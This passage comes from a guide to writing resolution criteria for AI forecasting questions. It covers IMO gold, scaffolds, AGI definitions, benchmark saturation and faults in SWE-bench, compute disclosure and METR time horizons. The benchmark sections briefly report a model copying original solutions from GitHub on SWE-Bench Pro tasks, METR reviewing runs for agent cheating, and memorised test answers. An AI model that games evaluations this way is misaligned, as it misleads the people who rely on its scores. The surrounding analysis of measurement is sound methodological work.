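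The survey also had the problem that later affected Montezuma's Revenge. It asked when each milestone would be feasible, whether or not anyone attempted it. The experts had put a 90% chance on AI being able to beat people at the mobile game Angry Birds by the time of the check, but no major lab seems to have seriously tried. The analyst counted only achievements that developers had made public, so the experts got no credit for a forecast that may well have been right. Although "feasible" describes the target better, "demonstrated" is far easier to check. A question writer who chooses "demonstrated" should also consider who would have a reason to attempt the milestone.

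A method clause is worth keeping if the method is part of what the author wants to know. An author asking how quickly machines learn needs a limit on practice, and should extend it to what the system has read about the game. An author asking whether AI can do school mathematics doesn't need to count the old exams the system trained on, because a new exam written after the model's release would prevent memorisation more reliably. The rule that the system must work from images prevents a person from typing out the questions for it, but the author could prohibit that directly.

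### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, with six problems set over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2019 a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Under the rules, the AI would receive the problems and give its answers in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It would get the same time as a student, and its makers would have to release it as open-source software before the contest.

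Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, used some of these rules in a bet. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Christiano put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and win "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". It is unclear whether "etc." included the Lean format and the open-source rule.

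Two Google DeepMind results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems show why a forecasting question should say which systems and achievements count. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, and OpenAI announced the same score for one of its own models.

| Grand Challenge rule | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
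|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score | No, by one point | Yes |
| Same time as students | No, up to three days for some problems | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean | Yes, except in geometry | No, in ordinary mathematical English |
| Open source before the contest | No | No |

Under the full rules of the Grand Challenge, the answer for 2025 is No. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that checks public predictions, counts a forecast of IMO gold as a hit because of the 35-point score. That forecast is the only hit among the five the site has settled.

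The looser reading is closer to what most people wanted to know. The Grand Challenge's organisers chose Lean to remove doubts about marking, when few people expected a program to write a convincing proof in English. In 2025 the IMO's own markers addressed those doubts differently, by grading Gemini's answers themselves. The Lean rule would still matter to anyone asking whether software could produce proofs that no person needs to check.

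The Manifold market on the bet would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. This was a sensible safeguard because the two people who knew what they had meant could overrule awkward wording, but it didn't define the achievement for anyone else. Yudkowsky had also described his side of the bet as a chance that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025, which would not require anyone to enter an AI in the contest.

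### Credit shared between people and AI

Question writers could assume that an AI would work alone on the Olympiad, but in research mathematics, people and AI can share the work. Suppose a mathematician chooses the approach to a famous problem and guides an AI through the early stages, and the AI then finishes the proof with little help. Suppose also that the proof is written in Lean and a computer has checked every step.

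Nobody would doubt that such a proof was correct, but questions about who found it could have opposite answers depending on their wording. "Will AI help to solve the problem?" is clearly Yes. "Will AI solve the problem without human mathematical input?" is No, because a mathematician guided the approach. People could argue at length over "Will AI solve the problem?" because the AI contributed to the final stages but needed the mathematician's guidance to reach them.

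A real market on Manifold about events in 2026 included the statement that an open Millennium problem "is solved, involving some AI assistance". The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. A proof of one of them by the mathematician and the AI above would satisfy the statement on any ordinary reading. The word "some" means that nobody has to decide how much credit the AI deserves, but the statement would also cover a proof by a mathematician who used a chatbot to tidy up the paper. A Yes would therefore not show that machines were doing mathematics on their own.

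"Solved" also needs a definition. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers an award. A question that depended on the prize could not resolve Yes before late 2028, whereas a question that accepts a computer-checked proof could have resolved within a day or so. The prize is good evidence to use if the question's author expects a human proof of doubtful correctness, but a proof in Lean makes most of the waiting unnecessary.

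Using a paper's author list to decide credit makes the answer depend on the publisher's policy. Many journals reserve authorship for people, so a paper there would name only the mathematician, however much of the proof the AI had found. Question writers should instead specify contributions that leave a record. For example, a question writer could ask whether a person supplied any step of the argument after giving the AI the problem, and require the developer to publish the prompts or a signed statement. The criteria should also state whether the answer defaults to No if neither is published.

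### Model, scaffold, team or person

Most AI products now combine a model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The choice of scaffold can decide how a forecasting question resolves. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI must work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the test's standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9%. ARC Prize also obtained 99% with a second scaffold adapted to OpenAI's system, according to a post quoted in Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A question about whether "GPT-6 Astra" would pass 90% could therefore resolve either way on launch day.

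A standard scaffold makes it easier to compare models over time and prevents developers from building knowledge of the test into the software. But it can hold back a model that works best with different tools, so it may understate what people can do with AI. If a question is about practical ability, its author should usually allow any scaffold and limit the human effort that goes into it. The Manifold market on whether AI could out-forecast Metaculus did this by allowing four months of one engineer's time.

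Even that limit assumes that engineers write scaffolds. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) recalls thinking in January that success would depend on a carefully handmade scaffold. By September GPT-6 Astra had built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of it. The model came close on its first attempt and won on its third, with access to the game's source code. A rule against "game-specific scaffolds" would disqualify this result. Adding "written by people" would allow it, and that wording fits most targets better because software the model writes for itself is part of what it can do. The question writer still has to decide separately about the source code and the number of attempts.

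It can also be unclear whether a team of agents counts as one AI system. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of one model defeated the game's final boss after 27 hours and 14 minutes, dividing the work through in-game chat and shared memory. Researchers could pause or stop the run but never intervened. Whether this was "an AI system" or four of them is largely a matter of convention. A question writer who wants to know what a customer could buy should count the whole team as one system, while one who wants to compare AI with a single human player might limit the number of agents that act at once. The team also controlled its characters through a programming library, so a rule like Metaculus' "visual inputs and standard controls" would exclude it regardless of the number of agents.

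Cost limits prevent a question from resolving on a result that nobody could afford to repeat. GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal used $571 of computing, while its 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000. A $10,000 limit would accept the Portal run and reject the ARC-AGI-3 score. Since prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen quickly, a fixed dollar limit becomes easier to meet each year. A cost limit suits a question about when AI will be cheap enough to use, but in a question about raw ability it only adds another way to get a misleading No.

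| What counts as the system | Suitable target | What the criteria should settle |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a standard scaffold | Progress between models | Version of the scaffold, and who runs the test |
| A model with any scaffold | The most that AI can do | Human effort, attempts, and access to answers or source code |
| A team of agents | Work that a customer could buy | Number of agents, total cost and time |
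| A person working with AI | Effects on science or the economy | What the person may contribute, and what record proves it |

Results from a person working with AI are the hardest to use as a measure of AI ability, because the person may be doing most of the work. They are still the right results to use for many questions about the economy. A hospital or a software company wants to know how much gets done and at what cost, and cares little about how much of the work the AI did.

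### Asking when AGI will arrive

Even a narrow question about AGI involves so many choices that some people doubt its date is worth forecasting. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who recounts the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, said that Astra's ARC-AGI result was impressive but no proof of AGI. A question about whether a major lab would "claim" to have developed AGI, like one Metaculus ran for 2025, would have been very hard to settle after Brockman's remarks.

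People still disagree about what should count as general AI, even when the definition is careful. Metaculus has a stricter question on "general AI", which requires robotic skills and a two-hour Turing test with images and audio. According to Longterm Wiki, Metaculus' administrators decide whether the Turing test is well designed. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put a 76% chance on the Metaculus question resolving because of an AI that the market's creator would not call AGI. So a definition can be too demanding in one respect, as with the Atari game, and too lenient in another.

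When a question defines its terms loosely, whoever is available to resolve it has to decide what they mean. RemNi, the user who created Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and a group of related markets, deleted the account. Moderators then discussed whether AGI should mean passing a very demanding Turing test or being able to replace any remote worker. One moderator, who had bet heavily on No, expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet and leaned towards the Turing test to avoid looking biased. That was an honest reason, but it was unrelated to what AGI is.

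The most developed version of the objection comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers should replace "when will AGI arrive?" with "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" They cite a survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between definitions that sound similar. Different ways of asking about the same definition can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

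Sarma and colleagues also provide much of the reply. Forecasts under different definitions have moved in the same direction. Between two consecutive surveys, they shifted by 13 years for the first of those milestones and 48 years for the second. Someone who doesn't believe either date can still learn from the change. Forecasters also disagree about more than words, since people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same definition and data. If everyone stopped forecasting dates, that disagreement would be harder to see.

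Metaculus' questions partly support this reply. Between June and the second half of 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved more than nine months earlier, and the median for general AI moved more than two years earlier, from February 2033 to November 2030. The tests are very different, so a shift in both suggests that forecasters had changed their minds about AI in general. But in the year before that, the median for weakly general AI moved 14 months later even as models improved. Anyone who followed only that question would have misjudged progress, at least partly because its test includes an old video game.

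An AGI date is much more useful as one of several forecasts, each with its own fixed definition, than as a date to plan around. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare responses in advance and tie them to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Such an event is easier to connect to a decision than "AGI" is, but someone still has to define "on their own", decide whether a team of agents counts, and find a company willing to run the project and publish the result.

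## Choosing a benchmark that can still measure progress on the resolution date

A benchmark gives a question writer a ready-made achievement, because it comes with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. But benchmarks wear out, some within a year, and a question may come due when its benchmark no longer reveals much about AI. This happens in four main ways:

- Saturation. The best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them.
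- Test errors. Some tasks reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Errors that reject correct answers hardly matter while most systems fail most tasks, but they account for a growing share of failures as systems improve.
- Contamination. Test questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory.
- Abandonment. Developers stop reporting scores, the test's owners stop maintaining it, or the site that lists the results closes.

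When test material ends up in a model's training data, the developer may decide not to report the score. In April 2026, Anthropic found that its training data contained many images from MMMU-Pro, a test that draws on university exams and textbooks. It could not tell how much this had helped its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it left the test out of its report. Anyone forecasting the best reported MMMU-Pro score would have had one fewer result to rely on.

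### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which AI developers often report or researchers often cite. Its saturation index compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models on each benchmark. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the two scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and about 0.02 when they are two standard errors apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

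Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant, so choosing a new benchmark offers little protection against saturation by itself. In an analysis of many properties together, however, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because a longer test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.

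Keeping the test questions secret did not reduce saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful benefit. The finding also concerns only saturation. Secrecy can prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a model that learns to do the tasks will still saturate the test. Tests curated by experts held up somewhat better than others of a similar age.

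Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from "stagnation", in which the best models' scores cluster below the highest possible score. The index cannot distinguish the two because it uses the best score so far as its estimate of the highest possible one. This matters for forecasting because scores that have stagnated may later spread out.

### The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and must change the code to fix or add it. Hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own solution check the result. The original SWE-bench of 2023 included many unfair problems, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each problem. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed.

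In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. According to Epoch AI, some respondents expected fast progress because AI companies were working hard to raise this score, and because scores often climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the range. Some who expected slower progress had based their forecasts on a starting score of 55%, because the organisers added o3's 71.7% several weeks after the survey opened.

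Two months after the survey closed, OpenAI published a possible explanation for the shortfall. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem, about the Python code checker pylint, was to add support for type hints in diagrams. Its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. Other problems had tests for features that their descriptions left out.

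If no model can solve those 82 problems, errors in the test limit even a sound system to 418 out of 500, or about 84%. This limit is the test's score ceiling. With that ceiling, a score of 80.9% is close to the maximum, and a forecast of 88% could never have come true. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same.

### Why the ceiling was soft

OpenAI's evidence showed that models could exceed 84%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced it. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every problem in the test. Each could reproduce the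 original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. If the 31 problems are all among the 82, a model trained on that kind of information could reach 449 out of 500, or 90%.

In its own runs, Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. It estimated the test's error rate at 5% to 10%, which would cap scores at 90% to 95%.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, averaged over five runs. Even if the model solved every sound problem, it must also have solved more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones to reach that score. One commenter in a discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* had not been sure that such a score was possible. Nine days after Anthropic's report, The Next Web (2026) reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which, unlike Mythos Preview, was publicly available.

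Memorisation may account for part of a model's SWE-bench score. When Anthropic removed the problems whose solutions the model seemed to have memorised, 8% to 15% of each SWE-bench test, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, but allowed that the model might have memorised some of the harder problems. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether both models had an advantage from their training. A strong model may also guess from the rest of a project's code what its programmers would have done, which is a useful skill but not what the test's designers set out to measure.

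The test's ceiling probably did not cause the forecasters' error. GPT-5.2 cannot have scored more than the record of 80.9%, or about 405 problems. If 31 of those were faulty, it solved at most 374 of the 418 sound ones and left at least 44 unsolved. This inference is weaker if GPT-5.2 needed several attempts to solve the 31, which OpenAI does not specify. Epoch AI also doubted that faulty problems had held scores down. The forecasters seem to have expected slightly too much of AI, since a model passed 88% just over three months after their deadline. They also trusted the test a lot. Above about 84%, a higher score partly reflects memory or good guesses about hidden requirements, so even a correct forecast of 88% would have been weak evidence about programming ability.

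The test could still measure progress when it appeared saturated. Before Mythos Preview, three leading models scored 80.6%, 80.8% and 80.9%, which gives a saturation index above 0.99. The record then rose by 13 points.

### Faults in the replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would switch too.

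*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task required a website to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address, so a solution that ignored the requirement could pass. In another task, the tests required a wrong answer because the project's programmers had made a mistake that they corrected only later.

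In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that 27.4% were broken, and one by software engineers found 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space while its hidden test expected two.

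The best score was already 80.3%, so the 70% ceiling obtained by subtracting 30% from 100% is too low. Tests that are too lenient raise scores instead of limiting them, and the engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Leaving those out gives a ceiling of about 75%, which is still too low. Some models had also been looking up the answers. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it passed. With access to GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them.

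Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed another 89. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work, and whenever one corrected a flagged task's instructions, another had to solve the task using only the new text. Claude Opus 5 failed only four of the remaining 642 tasks, a score of 99.4%. The errors had made the test look further from saturation than it was. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system had previously failed the same 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

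A question about a score "on SWE-bench Pro" may be ambiguous because the benchmark has more than one version. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that another group has published SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revises 102 tasks. Scores on different versions are not directly comparable unless the same systems are run on both.

### Estimating the ceiling and the headroom

Before choosing a benchmark, a question writer should estimate the highest achievable score, measure how far below it the best systems are, project when they will reach it, and check who maintains and runs the test.

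The best place to look for a ceiling is among the tasks that strong models usually fail, because faults that reject correct answers are concentrated there. A qualified reviewer should read a sample of these tasks and record faults that reject correct answers separately from faults that accept wrong ones, because only the former lower the ceiling. Reviewers will disagree. For SWE-bench Pro, a reader who checked the full set judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, well below the engineers' 34.1% for all faults. AI reviewers help, but the one described in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* matched human judgement on 87.3% of tasks when rating the clarity of the description and on only 68.5% when rating the tests. Giving the ceiling as a range is safer. For SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, 84% to 95% would have been reasonable.

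Forecasters also need to know that a benchmark has a maximum score. Epoch AI calculated a maximum of about 1.82 for RE-Bench from figures supplied in the AI Digest survey, yet some respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without considering a limit. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used a maximum of 1.67 for the same test. Question writers can prevent this mistake by including their best estimate of the maximum.

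Newer tests need the same check. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the grading program could not fully separate right results from wrong ones in 57 of the 146 tasks examined in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the grading for six of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output.

Headroom is the gap between the current best score and the ceiling, and it is easiest to judge as a number of tasks. In February 2026 the best system on SWE-bench Verified had solved about 405 of the 500 problems. That left 13 problems to solve by OpenAI's count of faulty problems, and 45 to 70 by Epoch AI's estimate. For scores near 80% on a test this size, the margin of error from chance is about 3.5 percentage points, or 17 problems, either way. If OpenAI's count had been a true limit, the headroom would have been smaller than that margin.

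The remaining tasks must also be difficult but solvable. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a benchmark's value as the sum of what each task contributes, and a task contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails don't help distinguish between models. Dan and colleagues tried to restore some difficulty by collecting 51 tasks that models from at least two of five families had failed. Scores on this "Hard" set ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, so it separated weaker systems well, but Claude Opus 5 missed only one task. The set therefore added almost no headroom for a question about the best score.

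### Projecting the saturation date

Benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few unsolved tasks remain. The logit scale makes this curve closer to a straight line. The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

Suppose the best score rose from 20% to 60% in the past year. The logit of 20% is ln(0.25) = −1.39 and the logit of 60% is ln(1.5) = 0.41, so the logit rose by 1.79. The logit of 90% is ln(9) = 2.20, which is another 1.79 higher. If the logit keeps rising at the same rate, the best system will reach 90% one year from now.

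Now suppose the test has a ceiling of 84%. The formula becomes ln(p / (0.84 − p)), because only failures below the ceiling count. The ratio rose from 0.20/0.64 = 0.3125 to 0.60/0.24 = 2.5, an eightfold increase. Another eightfold increase brings it to 20, which corresponds to a score of 80%. The same two data points therefore give a forecast of 80% instead of 90%, and no date for reaching 90%.

The ceiling matters much less for lower scores:

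| Score | Months after 60%, no ceiling | Months after 60%, ceiling of 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 7 | 12 |
| 83% | 8 | 20 |
| 90% | 12 | Never |

A question about reaching 70% would still be usable if the estimated ceiling were badly wrong, but the same error moves the projected date for 83% by a year.

When a benchmark's ceiling is soft, it is best to project scores both with and without it and give each projection some weight. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues projected scores on SWE-bench Verified with a similar curve and no allowance for test errors. Their forecast of 87% for January 2026 was about six points too high. They also expected a system to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Mythos Preview passed that mark on 7 April 2026, which a firm ceiling of 84% would have ruled out.

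The pace of progress is hard to estimate. OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of only 0.35 logit units. At that pace, the best score would have taken almost two more years to reach 93.9%, but it got there six weeks after OpenAI's post. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.6 units. A question writer who tries several plausible rates will get a wide range of saturation dates, and the earliest is the one to plan for.

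### Who maintains and runs the test

A model's score depends on who runs the test and how, as with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues ran it with a simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview at 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and at 92.1% after applying corrections to the tasks and raising the time limits to four hours.

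Independent testing does not remove this problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. It also says that an upgrade to Epoch AI's scaffold in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so a question that named Epoch AI as its source might have resolved Yes because of the upgrade. The official leaderboard gives every model the same instructions, but Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed in February 2026 that it did not include OpenAI's best coding model. A question about the "best score" should therefore specify who must run the test, which version to use and whether developers' own results count.

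Maintaining a benchmark costs money, and much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark producers will therefore spend too little on keeping tests valid, and that new tasks become more expensive to write as models improve. Their evidence on cost comes from one company's data on expert workers, so it shows little about how fast the cost rises. The reader who checked all of SWE-bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply, although Scale AI later helped with the V2 repair.

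In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. A question writer can use this list to look for public evidence that a benchmark is well maintained. A benchmark with no published audit may have as many faults as SWE-bench Pro, and their effect on its score will be unknown until someone checks.

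A question can still resolve after its benchmark is retired. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for models from July 2026, including an OpenAI model, although OpenAI had given up the test five months earlier. Vals AI, an independent tester, was still running it. A question that relied only on OpenAI's reports would have lost its source, but one that also accepted independent results could still have resolved.

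### Thresholds, dates and harder tests

The same benchmark can support several kinds of question, and they fail in different ways as scores approach the ceiling.

| Format | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed date | Plenty of headroom will remain | Outcomes bunch together near the ceiling |
| Threshold by a fixed date | The threshold is well below the ceiling | A Yes doesn't show how far scores went beyond it |
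| First date to pass a threshold | The timing of progress is what matters | Nobody may ever pass, or one lucky run may decide it |
| Score on a harder successor | The current test is nearly saturated | Few people have checked the new test for faults |

A first-to-pass date is often easier to interpret than a score. The AI Digest's median forecast was seven points too high, but only about three months early. The date also remains informative after the test saturates, because later scores can't change it. But a question about a date needs more detailed criteria. Mythos Preview was not available to the public when it passed 90%, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell short at 87.6%, so a question that required a public model would have stayed open. The criteria should also specify whether a single run is enough or the score must be an average, and how the question resolves if no model ever passes.

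Yes-or-no questions about a benchmark score are usually better asked at two or three thresholds than at one. If a test's highest achievable score is uncertain, forecasts for 50%, 65% and 80% would show how fast people expect progress to be, and only the 80% forecast would depend much on errors in the test.

A successor test leaves more room for scores to improve, but it has faults that few people have had time to find. Letting someone else choose the successor later is also risky. A clause that replaced SWE-bench Verified with whatever test OpenAI recommended would have selected SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and no test by the end of July. The question's author can avoid this risk by naming a harder test at the start and asking the same question about both.

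Even a very hard test may stop measuring progress before a question several years long resolves. If the best system scores 2% today and gains 1.79 logit units a year, it will pass 80% in three years. If it improves as fast as scores on SWE-bench Pro did in that benchmark's first eight months, it will pass 95% in less than two years. A benchmark question with a three-year deadline should therefore either use a test that today's systems almost entirely fail or ask when a system will first pass a level well below the ceiling.

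## Forecasting from compute and time horizons when methods and tests change

Question writers who distrust benchmark scores can instead ask about a model's inputs, such as its size or the computation its developer uses to train it, or about the length of the tasks it can complete, a scale with no obvious upper limit. Changes in AI have disrupted both kinds of forecast. Developers stopped publishing the inputs and found ways to improve models without increasing them, and the best-known measure of task length got new tasks twice in 2026.

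### Why compute looked safe, and what changed

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Around 2020, both seemed ideal for forecasting. OpenAI had published the parameter counts of GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), and anyone could estimate training compute from the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) showed that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. It therefore seemed that forecasters could predict much of AI progress if they could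 predict spending on chips.

Parameter counts lost their value for forecasting first. In 2022, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same compute, because it was trained on more than four times as much text. Many later models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so a question about its size has two defensible answers that differ by a factor of 18.

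Disclosure ended soon afterwards, when OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave neither the model's size nor its training compute. Any question about GPT-4's parameter count then had to rely on leaks and guesswork. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa found estimates of training compute for all 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, but for only 8 of the 27 closed systems and none of those released in 2026.

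Training methods changed too. The 6ND formula estimates the computation used to train a model on a body of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the formula leaves out the computation used in the model's many attempts at each problem. Models can also use more computation when they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better the longer it reasoned, so a single training run no longer corresponds to a single level of ability. Testing every system with the same limit on computation per answer doesn't fully solve this. Costa notes that a fixed limit can understate some systems' abilities or change how the systems rank.

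Better algorithms further weaken the connection between compute and ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A fixed compute threshold meant to identify dangerous or impressive models will miss more of them each year.

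When developers keep their compute figures private, outsiders can also misjudge algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model performs as well as older methods would have with 100 times its predecessor's compute. If outsiders believe the developer used 20 times its predecessor's compute, they will credit better methods with a factor of five. If the true figure was 10, better methods contributed a factor of 10, and a forecast that relies mainly on the supply of chips will predict progress that is too slow.

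### Questions about compute

Forecasting platforms offer little evidence on how such questions turn out. Ten questions on computing power and its price resolved in Metaculus' AI progress tournament. Those on graphics cards could use public prices. By contrast, the annulled Metaculus question about a US finding on 10²⁶ operations depended on private training runs. The government was interested in that figure because an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which may be why the question was annulled.

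A question about training compute has to specify which operations count. A developer might use them for the main training run, reinforcement learning, generating practice material with another model, or experiments it later discards. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A question writer could borrow that definition but would still need a rule for a developer that publishes nothing.

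Compute suits questions about inputs, such as how much companies will spend on chips or how many models a law will cover. It is a poor proxy for ability, partly because so few systems have figures for both. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI can do, had tested 26 of the closed systems in Costa's sample and none of the open-weight ones. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR score. An analyst can't tell from seven systems whether differences in score come from extra compute, better data or longer reasoning. The gaps in the data also depend on which companies choose to publish and when, so they aren't random.

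### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses ability in hours of human work. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Version 1.1 of the measure, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

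1. Skilled contractors attempt a task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or times from quality checks.
2. METR combines the AI model with a scaffold and has it attempt each task several times, within limits on time and tokens.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores those runs where necessary.
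4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent, the horizon h and a slope β. An agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

If an agent's 50% horizon is h, its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope of the curve relating success to task length. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours, so question writers have to specify which success rate they mean. Both horizons come from the same curve, so they aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

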